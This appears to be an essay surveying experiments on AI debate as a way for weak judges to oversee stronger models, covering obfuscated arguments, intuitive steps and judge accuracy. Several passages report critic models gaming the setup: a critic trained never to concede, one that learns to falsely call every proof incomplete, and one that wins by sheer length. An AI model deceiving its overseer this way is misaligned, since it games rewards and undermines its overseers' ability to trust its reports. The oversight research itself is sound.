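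A critic that knows a solution is wrong can fail to convince the judge for reasons other than an intuitive step. Suppose a solution gives the answer 96 and the critic works out that it should be 84, but can't find the mistake. In that case, its position resembles that of a debater facing an obfuscated argument. If it points to the mistake but the judge can't assess the point, the case is more like an intuitive step. The judge may also understand the point and stick to its first impression. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn, but they didn't analyse these critiques in detail, so the cause is unknown.

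A judge can't tell from a critic's objections when the critic has failed to find a flaw. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Another told it never to concede, because it might have missed a mistake, and to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, critics given either version rarely conceded, and they quibbled over the wording of problems when they had no better objection.

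The limit on the critic's length is another complication. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that the limit may also keep out substantive criticism, causing the judge to miss subtle flaws. If the critic has found a flaw but has no room to explain it, the flaw is not obfuscated, and a longer limit might be enough.

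### Better solutions and a misled judge

In a smaller reinforcement-learning study from July 2026, solutions improved while the judge became less accurate. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated problems from the two hardest levels of a standard collection of competition mathematics, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. With this judge, training by debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well.

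In the longer version of the debate, the solver could reply to the critic, and the critic then had the last word. After about 50 steps of training, the judge began rejecting many correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete, often just after saying that it looked correct. The solver kept improving anyway, apparently because a better solution was still its best chance of winning.

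The critic falsely claimed that a proof was incomplete, and the judge could have discovered this by reading a short solution. Because the critic didn't name the gap, it sounded like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. The protocol rejected correct answers, which is a failure of completeness, but neither obfuscation nor an intuitive step caused this. The researchers blamed their own rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection, honest or not, and let it speak last.

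Few flaws in these problems could have been hard to find. Kenton and colleagues point out that, before training, the debaters could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. The published results also come from a single random seed, so another run might give different results.

### A bug the critic couldn't demonstrate

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate the effects of training. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then selected the ones that did best with the judge, much as training would favor them. This cost about $500 per question. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B.

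The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, theorems to prove in Lean from miniF2F, and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. A reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programs and grids but lowered it on Lean proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference overall.

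Two of the programming debates show how hard it is to interpret a critic's success or failure. In one, the program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The program used the formula

N × M × (N × M + N − 1),

which is wrong. One critique tested it on two arms of length one, got 6 from the formula, and concluded that 6 was correct. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tested the same case and said that the answer should be 4, and the judge rejected the program outright.

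The correct answer is 5. The walk needs one step to reach the end of an arm, one to come back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but its own figure was also wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict from a faulty calculation.

In the other debate, the program had to find the cheapest combination of machines for a factory. The program was wrong, but Arcadia Alignment reports that even its strongest critic couldn't produce an input that broke it. The critic had named the faulty step, a shortcut that works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises, so the flaw wasn't hidden, though it could seem so. But the critic couldn't support its claim, because the program handles the example it offered correctly.

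A very small example would have been enough. Suppose the factory has to make three items a day. It can buy a large machine that makes three and costs 10, or small machines that make one each and cost 1. Three small machines do the job for 3. The program compares buying one small machine with buying two. Both options still need the large machine, so they cost 11 and 12, and the program treats further small machines as only adding to the cost. It never tries three, and reports a minimum of 10.

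Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard of intractability, the flaw was therefore not obfuscated. The argument also had no intuitive step, since any judge who saw this example could do the sums. The critic might have found it with more time to think. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for mistakes by writing in the text that the judge read. Such critics often allege several nonexistent flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge distrusts them.

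The other tasks are no better at revealing either failure, because Lean identifies the line where a proof fails, and anyone can test a proposed rule for a grid against the examples.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the solver's answer. They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its answer and nobody replies. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid test.

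They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is accurate 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 37.8%. The table shows how much debate raised this score compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

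| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

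The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. The gain also depends on the judge and its instructions. For the first pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and to 3.3 points when the judge was as strong a model as the debaters. Further replies after the critic's opening made no measurable difference.

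The results on grid puzzles show that a judge can check what it couldn't have found itself. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of these puzzles alone, but a critic greatly improved its verdicts. The critic can point to a square that doesn't fit the proposed rule, and the judge can compare that square with the examples. Debate is supposed to work when the judge can check a critic's point like this, so these results don't show whether it works for steps that only an expert can assess.

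The gpt-oss judge largely stopped checking when there was a critic, and instead summarised what the critic had said. A judge can check an alleged bug by working through the program on one input, and this judge did more checking without a critic, so it does not seem to have lacked the experience to assess the criticism. The critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so it had little useful information to add.

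*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps in five of eight pairings. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly picked out) fell from 87.5% to 46.6%. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the view of a better-informed critic, although the questions that critics get wrong are probably harder for judges too.

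A judge who defers to an expert on intuitive steps has no protection once the expert has a reason to lie. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no such reason, because they chose which side to take. A commenter objected that the setup was more like an elaborate grading procedure than a debate between opponents. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they hoped to train debaters under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules.

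Their paper also states that obfuscated arguments aren't directly relevant to its protocol. A better reason than the one it gives is that the solver never has to split its claim, so it can't spread a flaw across a large tree of subclaims. The paper's own reason is that the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal, but the theory concerns debates that split a claim repeatedly. Most of the critics' errors consisted of agreeing with a wrong answer, as a critic would if it missed a flaw. A critic that sincerely accepts a wrong answer has made an ordinary mistake, because in an obfuscated argument the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false.

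### Setting a higher bar for judges

Researchers use tasks with checkable answers because they need to know which debater was right. But the debaters can usually check the answer too, by running the program, comparing the grid or solving the problem again, so they don't have to work through a difficult argument. If the argument is short, they can also read all of it.

In a 2025 exchange with Barnes, Irving complained that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had examined the details of the problem. He hoped for more experiments with people and for new datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments.

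Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to test whether debate produces the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies test only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing such a margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

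In a large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no significant improvement.

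The judges still chose the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time, which is a failure by Barnes's standard. Her group had aimed for more than 90% accuracy in its physics debates. But the errors are not evidence of either obfuscated arguments or irreducible intuitive steps. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and some may have been reluctant to give it up. The disputed statements concerned facts that someone could look up without special experience, such as whether a plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

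If obfuscation led judges to the wrong answer in one debate in 50, nobody would notice it while judges were making many other errors. If judges were otherwise right 98% of the time, obfuscation would cause about half of their mistakes, and researchers could examine each one. Barnes's group found the problem in a similar way, by fixing one cause of failure after another until they reached one they couldn't fix.

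Pfau's proposed "proof advice" questions would come closer to testing an intuitive step. They ask about a textbook proof that only the debaters can see. For example, the question might be whether a textbook's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on a theorem about Fermat numbers, which have the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. One valid proof does, but a simpler one multiplies together any list of primes and adds one. If the book uses the simpler proof, the honest debater might argue that an introductory author would naturally choose it. A judge who has read many textbooks could weigh that argument better than one who has read none.

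If the honest debater could show the judge a verified line from the book, that would settle the debate, and the experiment would become another test of finding evidence in a hidden passage. If quotations were banned, researchers could hold the same debates before mathematicians and laypeople and measure how much experience helps. Pfau intended the questions as a stand-in for research advice, and noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting. Researchers would learn less about obfuscation from these questions, because both debaters know which claim about the proof is false.

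A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that varies either failure, though a wider search might find one. A direct test could repeat the RSA-2048 debate with numbers the researchers made by multiplying two primes. Debaters with a computer can factor a 40-digit number almost at once, but not a 600-digit one. If the honest debater found the false range for the short number but lost the debate about the long one, under the same rules and judge, the difficulty of factoring would be the likely cause.
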